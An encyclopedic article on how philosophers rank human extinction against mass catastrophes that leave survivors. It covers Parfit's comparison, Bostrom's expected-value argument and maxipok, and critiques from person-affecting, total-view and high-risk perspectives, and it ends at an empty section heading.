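# Human Extinction and Catastrophes That Leave Survivors: How They Are Ranked and Why the Ranking Is Disputed

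## Extinction, existential catastrophe and mass catastrophe

Human extinction means that no humans remain alive. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill most people on Earth but leave millions of survivors who go on having children. Some philosophers hold that extinction would be far worse than such a disaster, because only extinction removes the whole of humanity's future. Critics answer that this ranking makes the deaths of billions of people look minor. The dispute matters in practice because money and attention for preventing disasters are scarce, and the measures that best guard against extinction do not always save the most lives.

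People on both sides of the dispute talk about "extinction" and "existential" risk, but they don't always mean the same things. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the concern is premature extinction. She also thinks it is a mistake to focus on the biological species. If *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another creature with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling, the species would be gone, but nothing terrible would have happened. Her definition is therefore the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds no clear agreement on what "humanity" means in discussions of its extinction. Forecasters need a definition they can measure, and *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction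 risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, an analysis of predictions from a forecasting tournament, treats a human population below 5,000 as extinction.

Existential catastrophes include extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The most cited version of the concept, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), sorts the possibilities by whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", roughly the highest productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly attain. Humanity might die out before reaching it, or survive but never reach it, for instance because civilization collapses and nobody rebuilds it. Humanity might also reach it in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. An existential risk is a risk of any of these outcomes. The term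 is slightly misleading, since many people could still be alive in several of them.

A mass catastrophe is an event that kills hundreds of millions or billions of people and leaves survivors. The definition doesn't depend on what the survivors do afterwards, so an event can belong to one category and not another. A nuclear war that killed 99% of the world's population today would leave about 80 million survivors. Their descendants might rebuild over some centuries and end up with prospects about as good as those humanity had before the war. After the same war, they might instead farm at subsistence level until a natural disaster killed them all. In a third scenario, a world government uses advanced technology to make its own rule permanent. Nobody dies in the takeover, but most people born afterwards lead miserable lives.

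| Event | Extinction | Mass catastrophe | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| War kills 99%, survivors recover | No | Yes | No |
| Same war, survivors never recover | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent world tyranny, nobody dies | No | No | Yes |

The two wars are indistinguishable on the day the fighting stops, even by their death tolls. One of them is an existential catastrophe because of what happens over the following centuries. The condition of permanence is strict. As Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a catastrophe from which humanity ever recovers is not existential, even if the recovery takes many millennia.

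Because of that strictness, estimates that seem to describe the same danger can differ greatly. Shulman and Thornley cite two figures from the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years: about 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, and about 0.1% for an existential catastrophe caused by nuclear war. Both are judgement calls, but together they imply that Ord expects humanity to recover from roughly 49 out of 50 such wars. A reader who sees only the 0.1% could easily conclude that Ord considers nuclear war unlikely, although his estimate for the war itself is fifty times higher.

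### How many deaths make a global catastrophe

"Global catastrophic risk" is the loosest of the common terms. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use it for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, does not qualify. One that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses does, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed. Bostrom and Cirkovic deliberately leave the range between these examples vague. Later writers have tended to set a definite threshold. Baum (2009), in his review of the volume, and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), both give it as 10 million deaths or $10 trillion.

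Other authors set much higher thresholds. The Global Challenges Foundation, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes, uses 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. Shulman and Thornley reserve "global catastrophe" for events that kill at least 5 billion people, about three fifths of everyone now alive. That is 500 times the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic give as a clear case. Lawmakers have also set thresholds, in AI law and in US statute.

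The threshold for a global catastrophe determines whether history includes any examples of recovery from one. By Bostrom and Cirkovic's standard, global catastrophes have happened many times. Their partial list includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the 1918 influenza, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Civilization survived all of them, so under this definition it is reasonable, and perhaps reassuring, to say that humanity has always bounced back from global catastrophes. By Shulman and Thornley's standard, there has never been a global catastrophe, so the same claim is empty because there is no record of recovery.

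In *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, a 2015 post for the charity evaluator GiveWell, Nick Beckstead avoids the terms "global catastrophic" and "existential" because people use them differently and because whether an event deserves either label can depend on long-term consequences that are very hard to predict. He uses two levels instead. At level 1, a single unbroken chain of events kills hundreds of millions of people, as a very severe pandemic might. At level 2, the chain ends in human extinction, as it would if someone engineered a pathogen that killed everyone. This lets anyone classify an event by its death toll and consider its effect on the future separately. Beckstead notes that Bostrom's definition of existential risk leaves open whether it includes level 1 events.

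Level 1 has little historical precedent. The GiveWell post gives a range of 40 to 85 million deaths for the Second World War, or 2 to 4% of the world's population, and 50 to 100 million for the 1918 influenza. Only the Black Death comes close in proportion, with 75 to 200 million deaths, or 17 to 45% of the people then alive. But it struck before the rapid scientific and social progress of recent centuries, so it is weak evidence about whether such progress would survive a comparable catastrophe.

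### Expected value and longtermism

Most arguments in this field compare uncertain outcomes by their expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a health ministry can fund only one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 100 lives. The second has a 1 in 100 chance of saving 20,000 lives and a 99 in 100 chance of saving nobody. The second programme's expected value is 0.01 × 20,000, or 200 lives, so by this measure it is twice as good. This is the textbook method for ordinary decisions, but its use is controversial when probabilities are tiny and stakes are vast.

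Greaves uses expected value to repair a weakness in the definition of existential catastrophe. If the term means an event that in fact destroys most of the value of the future, nobody can apply it with certainty until the future is over. A tyranny that looks permanent might fall after two hundred years. She therefore considers calling an event an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the *expected* value of humanity's future, judged on the evidence available at the time. The yardstick is the loss that immediate, painless extinction would bring. In simplified form, an event C qualifies if

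E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where V is value, X is immediate painless extinction and α is whatever counts as "a large fraction". Greaves suggests that 90% would do for α, and that 50% would also be reasonable.

The war that kills 99% can illustrate this with invented values: 100 for an intact future, 1 for a future of permanent subsistence farming, and 0 for extinction. These values leave out the deaths in the war itself. If survivors have a 10% chance of never recovering, the expected value after the war is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1, or 90.1. The loss is 9.9 points, compared with 100 for extinction, and is far below either cutoff. If the chance of never recovering is 60%, the expected value is 40.6 and the loss is 59.4 points, so the war counts as an existential catastrophe with α at 50% but not at 90%. Two people who agree about the war's destruction and death toll can therefore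 still classify it differently, because they disagree about either the odds of recovery or where to set α.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-run future are a key moral priority. Its strong form holds that these effects are the most important feature of our most important decisions. The view starts from the premises that people who will live in a thousand years matter and that there could be a great many of them. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) draws on longtermism to argue for reducing extinction risk, and Bostrom's rule of thumb "maxipok", to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, reflects similar thinking. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the main complaint against longtermism is that concern for hypothetical future lives can distract from catastrophes that people, particularly marginalized and indigenous peoples, are already living through.

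Longtermism supports giving extinction nearly all the attention only if survivors of any lesser catastrophe would recover, leaving humanity's long-term prospects much as they were. In the GiveWell post, Beckstead accepts for the sake of argument that the far future has overwhelming moral importance, but still rejects an almost exclusive focus on level 2 events. He calls his position "dual focus" and argues that anyone who cares about humanity's long-term potential should also work to prevent level 1 events, because civilization might not fully recover from one.

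### Parfit's three outcomes

Much of this literature draws on a comparison from a 1984 passage by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit describes three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Everyone can agree that these are listed from best to worst. Parfit asks which difference is greater, the one between peace and the 99% war or the one between the 99% war and the 100% war.

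Parfit supposes that most people think the step from peace to a war that kills 99% of humanity is greater than the step from that war to one that kills everyone. He believes that the second step is "very much greater". Measured in deaths alone, his view would be absurd. At today's population, the first step adds about 8 billion deaths and the second about 80 million more, so the first is 99 times the size of the second.

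Parfit's reason is that civilization began only a few thousand years ago, while the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If humanity survives, everything so far may be a tiny fraction of civilized history, and the 100% war would prevent all the rest. He compares this possible history to a day of which only a fraction of a second has passed. The comparison is accurate, since 5,000 years out of a billion corresponds to about 0.43 seconds of a day.

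The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the loss of all those later lives is very bad, even though the people who would have lived them never exist. The second is that the 99% war leaves the long future more or less available to the survivors. If they never recover, the 99% war has already caused most of the loss that Parfit attributes to the difference between it and the 100% war. Parfit leaves this second assumption largely unstated. He specifies how many people die in each of the three outcomes, but not what the remaining 1% go on to do.

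### Direct harm and long-run effect

Parfit's comparison depends on splitting the badness of a catastrophe into two parts. One is direct harm, which includes the deaths, injuries, grief and hunger suffered by the people caught in the event. The other is the event's long-run effect on everything that comes later, including whether anyone exists. Shulman and Thornley start from the same split when they give two main reasons why a nuclear war, a deadly pandemic or an AI disaster would be so bad. It could kill billions of people, and it could cause extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization.

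Direct harm and long-run effect can vary independently. A war that kills 99% of people but is followed by full recovery does immense direct harm and may have a comparatively small long-run effect. Instant, painless extinction would involve no suffering but would cut off every later life. In practice, the boundary between the event and its aftermath is blurry. Greaves gives the example of a pandemic like COVID-19, where the deaths clearly belong to the event but the damage to schooling, economies and culture plays out over years. She argues that in existential catastrophes, most of the lost value lies outside the event on any natural way of drawing its limits, spread over the whole future humanity would otherwise have had.

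How much worse an existential catastrophe would be than other global catastrophes can't be settled by counting deaths. Bostrom and Cirkovic concede that the answer depends "very sensitively" on disputed issues in value theory, particularly how much weight to give the lives of possible future people. Someone who gives those lives no weight and counts only deaths will conclude that a war that kills everyone is about 1% worse than a war that kills 99% of people.

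## The argument for putting existential risk first

A year before Parfit published his three outcomes, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) argued in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that anyone who puts a number on extinction should include the future people who would never live. He and his colleagues had just calculated that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could block out the sun and freeze continental interiors for months, which he called nuclear winter. Extinction now seemed possible, whereas several hundred million deaths had previously seemed a reasonable upper limit. Sagan was answering people who said this made a difference of only one order of magnitude, since the world's population was about ten times the earlier death toll.

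His own number assumes a constant population of about 5 billion, lifetimes of about 100 years, and a future of ten million years, which he gives as typical for a successful species. That makes 100,000 successive lifetimes, or 500 trillion people still to come. He concluded that the stakes of extinction are a million times greater than those of a war that kills 500 million. He also suggested measures that don't count people, such as the loss of culture, of science, and of the significance our ancestors' lives have because they contributed to their descendants' future.

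Sagan saw a large nuclear war as the source of both dangers, so preventing it would prevent both. But he discussed one proposal that could have reduced one danger without reducing the other, which was to replace existing weapons with small warheads that burrow underground before exploding. These start few fires, and even several thousand of them might not cause a nuclear winter. A world armed only with them would be much safer from climatic catastrophe, but they would also be ideal for a surprise attack on missile silos. Sagan considered this a serious difficulty, partly because enough older weapons would remain during the changeover to cause a nuclear winter anyway.

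### The premises

Bostrom built a more general argument over three texts. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, separated existential risks from other disasters and proposed maxipok. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, contrasted existential catastrophe with a collapse from which civilization recovers. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom spelled out his moral assumptions and estimated the size of the future. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

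1. People's lives usually have significant positive value, and this value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
2. For a life of a given length and quality, it makes no difference when someone lives it, or whether that person exists yet.
3. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, the number of lives still to come could be astronomically large.
4. An existential catastrophe forfeits most of the value of that future. Any other catastrophe, however deadly, leaves it within reach.
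5. The right way to compare uncertain outcomes is by expected value.
6. Therefore, even a very small reduction in existential risk is worth more than almost any other good that an altruist could provide.

Bostrom presents the first two premises as a simplified version of one important class of moral theories. He doesn't defend them, and he says he won't try to settle which theory is correct.

The second premise combines two claims that people can accept separately. One is that a life in the distant future counts as much as a life today. Economists often discount future benefits, and Bostrom acknowledges in *Existential Risks* that the harm to future generations depends on whether and how much we discount. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now counts for about one 21,000th of a present life. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would then count for about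 as much as one billion present lives of 100 years each, fewer than the number of people alive today. The other claim is that creating a new life adds value in the same way as preserving an existing one. Someone can reject discounting entirely and still deny that a person who never exists has lost anything.

The fourth premise is partly true by definition, but deciding which real events count as existential catastrophes requires evidence. Like Parfit's comparison, the argument ranks extinction far above a war that leaves survivors only if the survivors would probably rebuild. In 2009 Bostrom found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humans would survive but never recover from. He had been less confident in 2002, when he noted that survivors might lack the easily accessible coal, oil and minerals that earlier societies had used up.

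### Ten million billion lives

To estimate what an existential catastrophe would destroy, Bostrom starts with human beings who never leave Earth. Like Parfit, he supposes that the planet stays habitable for at least another billion years. He also assumes that it can sustainably support at least a billion people, about an eighth of today's population. With lives of about 100 years, the calculation is:

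10^9 people × 10^9 years = 10^18 years of life

10^18 years of life ÷ 100 years = 10^16 lives

The second figure is ten million billion lives. It is 20 times Sagan's total, because Bostrom assumes a hundred times as many years but only a fifth as many people at any one time.

Now suppose that some policy cuts existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, for example from 10% to 9.999999%. As a probability, this is a change of 10^-8. Multiplying it by the number of lives at stake gives:

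10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

So this tiny change has the same expected value as saving 100 million lives. No opinion poll or risk model could detect it, and nobody could check afterwards whether the policy had worked.

The calculation treats the potential size of the future as if it were the expected size. Preventing a catastrophe this century secures 10^16 lives only if nothing else destroys humanity during the following billion years. Bostrom describes estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century as fairly typical, though he stresses that they rely heavily on subjective judgement. If every later century carries a 10% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to last about ten more centuries after surviving this one. At a billion lives per century, that is 10 billion lives, and the same policy would be worth 100 lives, a million times less than before.

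Bostrom's larger figure therefore depends on risk eventually falling to a very low level and staying there. He gives several reasons to expect this once humanity reaches technological maturity. Once people have many self-sustaining colonies in space, a disaster on one planet couldn't kill everyone. Fewer dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and a civilization with superintelligent advice could foresee threats better than we can. These reasons are plausible but speculative, and they apply only after humanity has survived the more dangerous period before maturity.

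### Space settlement and digital minds

Other assumptions make the future much larger. Bostrom gives 10^34 years of life as a lower bound for biological humans who spread through the part of the universe they could reach. He assumes that for every thousand stars, one planet could support a billion people for a billion years. Each planet would provide 10^18 years of life, so reaching the total would require settling about 10^16 planets. Bostrom accepts that these assumptions are debatable, but says the result would still be astronomical if they were wrong by a few orders of magnitude.

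A still larger estimate concerns whole-brain emulations, which are computer simulations detailed enough to reproduce human minds. Bostrom starts from the futurist Robert Bradbury's estimate that advanced computers powered by a single star could perform 10^42 operations per second. If a human brain performs 10^17 operations per second, one star could power 10^25 minds at once. Assuming that stars last 5 billion years on average, Bostrom arrives at a lower bound of 10^54 years of subjective life, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

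This estimate also requires the emulations to be conscious and their lives to count as much as those of biological people. Bostrom thinks the value of advanced machines would depend on whether they feel anything. One of his examples of an existential catastrophe is a rich and capable future in which machines without experiences have replaced humans.

| Future | Number of lives | Expected value of cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point |
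|---|---|---|
| Earth for 10 million years (Sagan) | 5 × 10^14 | 5 million lives |
| Earth for a billion years (Bostrom) | 10^16 | 100 million lives |
| Biological humans in space (Bostrom) | 10^32 | 10^24 lives |
| Emulated minds in space (Bostrom) | 10^52 | 10^44 lives |

The last column applies Bostrom's method to each estimate, and like his own calculation it assumes that avoiding catastrophe secures the whole future.

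Bostrom gives the largest estimate, 10^52 lives, only a 1% chance of being correct, and considers a reduction in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. He says this reduction would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. His inputs actually give 10^30, because a 1% chance of 10^52 lives is equivalent to 10^50 lives, and the reduction in risk is 10^-20. The published figure is too low by a factor of ten billion, but correcting it doesn't change his conclusion. The numbers are so large that even big errors in the estimate of how many people could live would hardly affect the argument. Its weak points are the moral premises and the assumption that anyone can tell which actions reduce the risk.

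### Saving a billion lives

Bostrom writes that "one might consequently argue" from these figures that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has more expected value than saving a billion lives for certain. Saving a billion lives would also raise or lower existential risk, and he thinks this indirect effect almost certainly matters more than the direct benefit.

Even on the Earth-only estimate of 10^16 lives, a billion lives is only one ten-millionth of the total, so saving them is worth as much as reducing existential risk by 0.00001 percentage points. Whether a billion people live or die would affect governments, wars, economies and scientific research for generations. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these effects together changed the chance of existential catastrophe by less than such a small amount.

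But a large effect could be good or bad. The extra billion people might include scientists who prevent a pandemic, or they might speed up the development of a dangerous weapon. If nobody has any idea which is more likely, the two possibilities cancel out in an expected-value calculation, leaving only the value of the billion lives themselves. But if mass death tends to make the world more dangerous, the long-run effect is a further and much stronger reason to prevent it. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's premises could therefore put great effort into preventing mass catastrophes, as Beckstead recommends, though chiefly because of what the deaths would lead to.

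In a note to this passage, Bostrom warns that theories that add up value this way have unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances. The estimate for emulated minds illustrates the problem with small chances. If 10^52 lives are at stake, a project with one chance in 10^40 of preventing an existential catastrophe has an expected value of 10^12 lives. By this reasoning, the project would be a thousand times better than certainly saving a billion people, even if the only reason to believe it had that chance were a far-fetched story.

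### What Bostrom wrote about past disasters

Each of the three texts contains a passage comparing historical or imagined mass death with the whole future of humanity. Critics, including the philosopher Émile Torres, have quoted these passages as evidence that mass death counts as minor in the argument.

The 2002 passage begins by listing dangers that people have faced repeatedly, including epidemics, earthquakes, Chernobyl and both world wars. Bostrom calls such events tragic for the people immediately affected, but writes that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He says they haven't significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or determined the long-term fate of the species.

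His immediate point is that people developed their attitudes to risk through trial and error, and nobody can learn that way from an extinction. He distinguishes "terminal" risks, which destroy or permanently cripple their victims, from "endurable" ones, which leave a possibility of recovery. Calling a global risk endurable, he says, doesn't mean it is "acceptable or not very serious". He gives a conventional world war and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as examples of endurable but "extremely horrible" events. He adds that a disaster can be endurable for humanity and terminal for a persecuted ethnic group.

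The claim about total suffering is hard to accept if it covers only people who have lived so far, since the Second World War alone killed at least 40 million. It is easier to defend if the total includes future people, because even 85 million deaths are less than one hundred-millionth of 10^16 lives. But the deaths of all 8 billion people now alive would also be less than one millionth of that total. Any possible number of present deaths would look negligible in this comparison, so it doesn't measure how much those deaths matter in themselves.

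In 2009 Bostrom considered disasters that destroy global civilization without causing extinction, such as a pandemic that kills 95% of people but spares isolated groups. He wrote that humanity as a whole could potentially recover from such a collapse and, adapting Neil Armstrong's words, described it as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". He called existential catastrophe qualitatively different from a "mere" collapse (his quotation marks), but added that in our moral and prudential attitudes "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes".

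This second sentence makes clear that Bostrom doesn't think a massacre on that scale would be a small matter for the people in it. But he keeps the ranking. Two outcomes can both be unimaginably bad while one is vastly worse than the other, and four years later Bostrom published calculations of how large the difference might be.

The 2013 paper includes a graph of world population over the previous century. Bostrom suggests that people might try to imagine an existential catastrophe by thinking of something slightly worse than the world wars, the Spanish flu or the Holocaust. He points out that these events barely show on the graph, at most as a slight, temporary fall in the rate of growth. In his view, existential catastrophes are especially bad because they destroy the future, and a sharp drop in population or average quality of life would be only a small part of the loss.

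The graph supports only a claim about population size. Births elsewhere can offset millions of murders in a world total, and the line would look the same whether people died peacefully or under torture. Under Bostrom's first two premises, new lives can make up for lost ones in the sum of value, so population is at least relevant to his calculation. Population would be a poor measure for anyone who thinks the Holocaust was terrible because of what the murderers did to particular people.

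### Maxipok and its limits

If existential risk matters this much, a person trying to do the most good could use it to guide most large decisions. Bostrom's rule for doing this, maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

Maxipok differs from the better-known rule maximin, which favours the action with the best worst-case result. Because humanity can never eliminate existential risk, the worst case is imminent extinction whatever anyone does. Under maximin, we would therefore choose whatever is best on the assumption that extinction is imminent. Bostrom says this implies that we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow. Maxipok instead favours the action that makes survival with good prospects most likely.

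The rule ignores differences between OK outcomes. Suppose that one policy leaves the world at peace with a 0.10% chance of existential catastrophe. Another lowers the chance to 0.09% but is certain to cause a war that kills a billion people, after which humanity recovers. Maxipok favours the second policy. So does the 10^16 calculation, since a reduction of 0.01 percentage points is worth 10^12 lives, a thousand times the war's death toll. Using the rule this way also assumes that futures without an existential catastrophe are similar enough in value that the differences between them do not matter.

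Bostrom's rule is less sweeping than this example suggests. In 2002 he called it at best a rule of thumb and denied that it has absolute validity, because there are clearly moral objectives other than preventing existential disaster. In 2013 he also explicitly restricted it to "impersonal moral action", meaning action out of concern for humankind as a whole. A parent deciding how to care for a sick child, or someone keeping a promise to a friend, isn't acting from that kind of concern. He sees the rule's main use as helping altruists set priorities, since they have limited resources and may otherwise spend them on projects that feel good but achieve little.

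These limits leave open how much the rule should count against other moral duties. Bostrom describes one extreme case in which preventing existential catastrophe overrides a major duty. He imagines that a new technology will soon allow rogue states or lone individuals to destroy the biosphere, and some country refuses to accept controls on the technology. If persuasion and pressure fail, he thinks other states would have a responsibility to use force, even before that country has attacked anyone. He adds that they should use no more force than necessary and might owe the country's people compensation.

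Bostrom's advice about research and public attention affects lesser disasters more directly. He worries that new money for studying existential risk would go mainly to global catastrophic risks that involve little or no existential risk. He also worries that governments could exploit fear of speculative dangers to justify aggression or oppressive security measures. In a note, he suggests the possible remedy of keeping the total amount of concern about risk roughly constant and shifting more of it towards existential risk. People would then worry less about smaller risks, such as a terrorist attack or natural disaster that kills a few thousand people. He doesn't say whether the same should apply to a disaster that kills a billion.

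### Reasons that don't depend on the number of lives

Bostrom also argues that many people who reject his first two premises still have reason to prevent existential catastrophe. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases ethics in this area on a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast shared project. That project includes the search for knowledge, the improvement of society, and people's hopes for their children and grandchildren. An existential catastrophe would end it or drastically reduce its scope. Other people may think we have a duty to pass on what we inherited from our ancestors. Existential catastrophe would also frustrate many strong preferences of people alive now, and Bostrom considers it plausible that most of the world's population would, after careful reflection, support preventing it.

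Another reason is that we are uncertain about what is valuable, and our descendants may understand this much better than we do. If so, Bostrom argues, we should preserve their ability to recognize good outcomes and bring them about, even though we can't yet describe those outcomes. An existential catastrophe would permanently remove that ability.

These reasons greatly broaden the case for preventing extinction, but they don't support the same ranking. None of them implies that reducing the risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Bostrom accepts that moral theories may differ substantially over how bad an existential catastrophe would be and how much priority preventing it deserves. He cites the philosopher James Lenman, who argues that it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, provided it isn't too soon.

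## Whether the loss of future people makes extinction worse

Parfit's comparison and Bostrom's calculation both count people who are never born as a loss. The deaths alone can't explain why extinction would be so much worse than other disasters. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference is that if humanity survives, other people will outlive them. Philosophers disagree about why that matters, and some deny that it does, so they also disagree about whether the step from peace to a 99% war is worse than the step from a 99% war to a 100% war.

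### Adding up lives

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being, added up over everyone who ever lives. Suppose the survivors of the 99% war recover fully. Compared with peace, that war means the loss of about 7.9 billion lives. Killing the remaining 1% would add 80 million deaths and, on Bostrom's Earth-only figure, prevent 10^16 future lives, a loss over a million times larger. On this view, extinction would be almost as bad if nobody died early. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes" (quoted in Torres 2025, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*).

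Critics object that the total view treats people as mere containers for well-being. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a reply to the philosopher Johann Frick, argues that a utilitarian can instead value well-being for the sake of the particular people who have it. This makes the view more humane but doesn't change the total well-being it counts.

The argument from the total view also requires future lives to be good on balance. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, a preprint, doubts that anyone can know this. The usual estimates assume good lives for between 100 million and 10 billion years, while the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political forecasts declined towards chance after about five years. If we are completely ignorant of whether the distant future will be good or bad, the good and bad possibilities cancel out, and Kruus finds that reducing existential risk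 does less good per dollar than some global health charities. But complete ignorance is a strong claim, since people generally try to improve their own and their children's lives, which is some reason to lean towards a good future. A slight lean is enough, because even if the future is only one thousandth as good in expectation as Bostrom assumes, the equivalent of 10^13 good lives is still at stake.

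### Bad for whom?

On person-affecting views, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. People who never exist aren't deprived of anything, so going from 99% of people killed to 100% adds only the last 80 million deaths, a much smaller loss than going from peace to 99%. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian philosopher who holds a person-affecting view, concludes that we have no obligation to keep humanity going if everyone freely decides not to have children. Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject. On this argument, nobody would have grounds to reject a principle allowing extinction if extinction imposed nothing on living people against their will.

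Extinction could still be unusually bad for the people alive when it happens. Torres argues that knowing the whole species is about to end could cause despair that no other disaster would, since people usually comfort each other with the thought that life will go on. That despair would make the last step worse, but for the last step to outweigh the first, the despair would have to be as bad as another 7.8 billion deaths.

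Person-affecting reasoning that removes future people from the case against extinction also has the awkward consequence of removing them from the case against a collapse that leaves survivors. A war that killed 99% of people would change who meets whom, and therefore who is born, from then on. Someone born into poverty three centuries later couldn't complain that the war had made her worse off, because without it she would never have existed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. On the strictest person-affecting view, the poverty of later generations is no reason to prevent the war, provided their lives are worth living.

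### Valuing humanity without counting people

Many people think extinction would be a further loss but don't think we should create as many happy people as possible. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) suggests that humanity has "final value", or value for its own sake, and that the fitting response is to sustain it. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, explains that Frick compares humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Similarly, someone who values a cathedral wants it preserved but need not want more cathedrals built.

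The philosopher Samuel Scheffler reaches a similar position by asking what it is to value anything. Scheffler (2024) holds that valuing something involves believing it valuable, as well as being disposed to feel various emotions about it and to regard those emotions as merited. Elsewhere he argues that valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to last. Extinction would end singing, friendship, jokes and every other human activity we value, so part of our horror at extinction is horror at losing all of these at once.

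Neither view implies a definite ranking of Parfit's steps. Only the last step, from the 99% war to the 100% war, ends humanity. How large that loss is compared with 7.9 billion deaths depends on how much weight humanity's existence has, which neither view specifies. The 99% war would also destroy many languages, traditions and works of art, so some of what Scheffler wants to preserve would be lost in the first step. The ranking also depends on what counts as humanity's survival. Finneron-Burns notes that Frick raises this question without giving a positive answer.

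Fanciullo objects that these views imply a future with more bad lives than good can be better than extinction. He imagines a long future in which every life is barely not worth living, then changes the lives one at a time until every life is barely worth living. Just before the halfway point, total well-being is slightly negative. If humanity's existence has value of its own, that value should be able to outweigh a small enough shortfall, which would make this future better than extinction. He finds this implausible, and he thinks it would be arbitrary to cancel humanity's value in exactly these cases. The objection is weaker against Parfit's comparison, where the later lives are supposed to be good. Frick or Scheffler could also accept a small trade-off, much as people accept some hardship to keep a language alive.

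### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres classifies these positions by distinguishing the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the process of going extinct. A violent extinction would then be the worst possible catastrophe because it would have the most victims, while an extinction through freely chosen childlessness might not be bad at all. On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, because of the lives, projects or valuable things that would never exist.

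On a graph of badness against the percentage of people killed, the line rises on both kinds of view as more people die. At 100% it levels off on an equivalence view and jumps on a further-loss view. Pro-extinctionists think it is better for humanity not to exist, but most of them, such as the philosopher David Benatar, oppose killing anyone and recommend having no children. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and wants strong measures against extinction because of the suffering and death it would probably involve.

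The view that extinction involves a further loss, beyond the deaths it causes, doesn't automatically support Parfit's ranking, because that loss could be small. For the step from 99% killed to 100% to be worse than the step from peace to 99%, the further loss has to be worse than about 7.8 billion deaths.

| View | What the step from 99% to 100% adds | Larger step |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, with a long and good future | 80 million deaths and all later lives | 99% to 100% |
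| Person-affecting views | 80 million deaths, and perhaps added despair | Peace to 99% |
| Humanity valued for its own sake | 80 million deaths and the end of humanity | Depends on the weight given to humanity |

### If the risk stays high

The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* grants that future lives count and that their value adds up. He argues that people who believe extinction risk is very high should expect there to be relatively few of them. His starting point is a simple model from Ord. Each century of human life has the same value v, each century carries the same risk r, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

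V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 4v. Humanity can expect to complete four more centuries, or five counting the one in which it dies out. At a risk of 0.1%, it can expect to complete 999.

Now suppose we remove some fraction f of this century's risk and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving secures this century and the expected value of the later ones, which together are worth v/r. The gain is therefore:

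f × r × v/r = f × v

The gain from halving this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect five more centuries if it survives this one. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, which gains 10% of five centuries, or half a century. At a risk of 2% per century, halving this century's risk gains 1% of 50 centuries, also half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century of human life.

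A high risk of extinction can even reverse Parfit's ranking for someone who accepts the total view. Suppose 8 billion people live in each century, the extinction risk is always 20% per century, and survivors of the 99% war take three centuries to rebuild, during which there are too few of them to affect the sum. There are then 32 billion expected future lives after peace and 16.4 billion after the 99% war. Going from peace to the 99% war means 7.9 billion deaths and the loss of 15.6 billion expected future lives, a total loss of 23.5 billion. Going from 99% to 100% loses only about 16.5 billion. If the survivors recovered immediately, the second loss would be larger than the first, but by a factor of four rather than a million.

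Thorstad checks whether more generous assumptions make reducing the risk more valuable. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times the present one, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth half a present century. In the original model, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth five ninths of a present century.

### The time of perils

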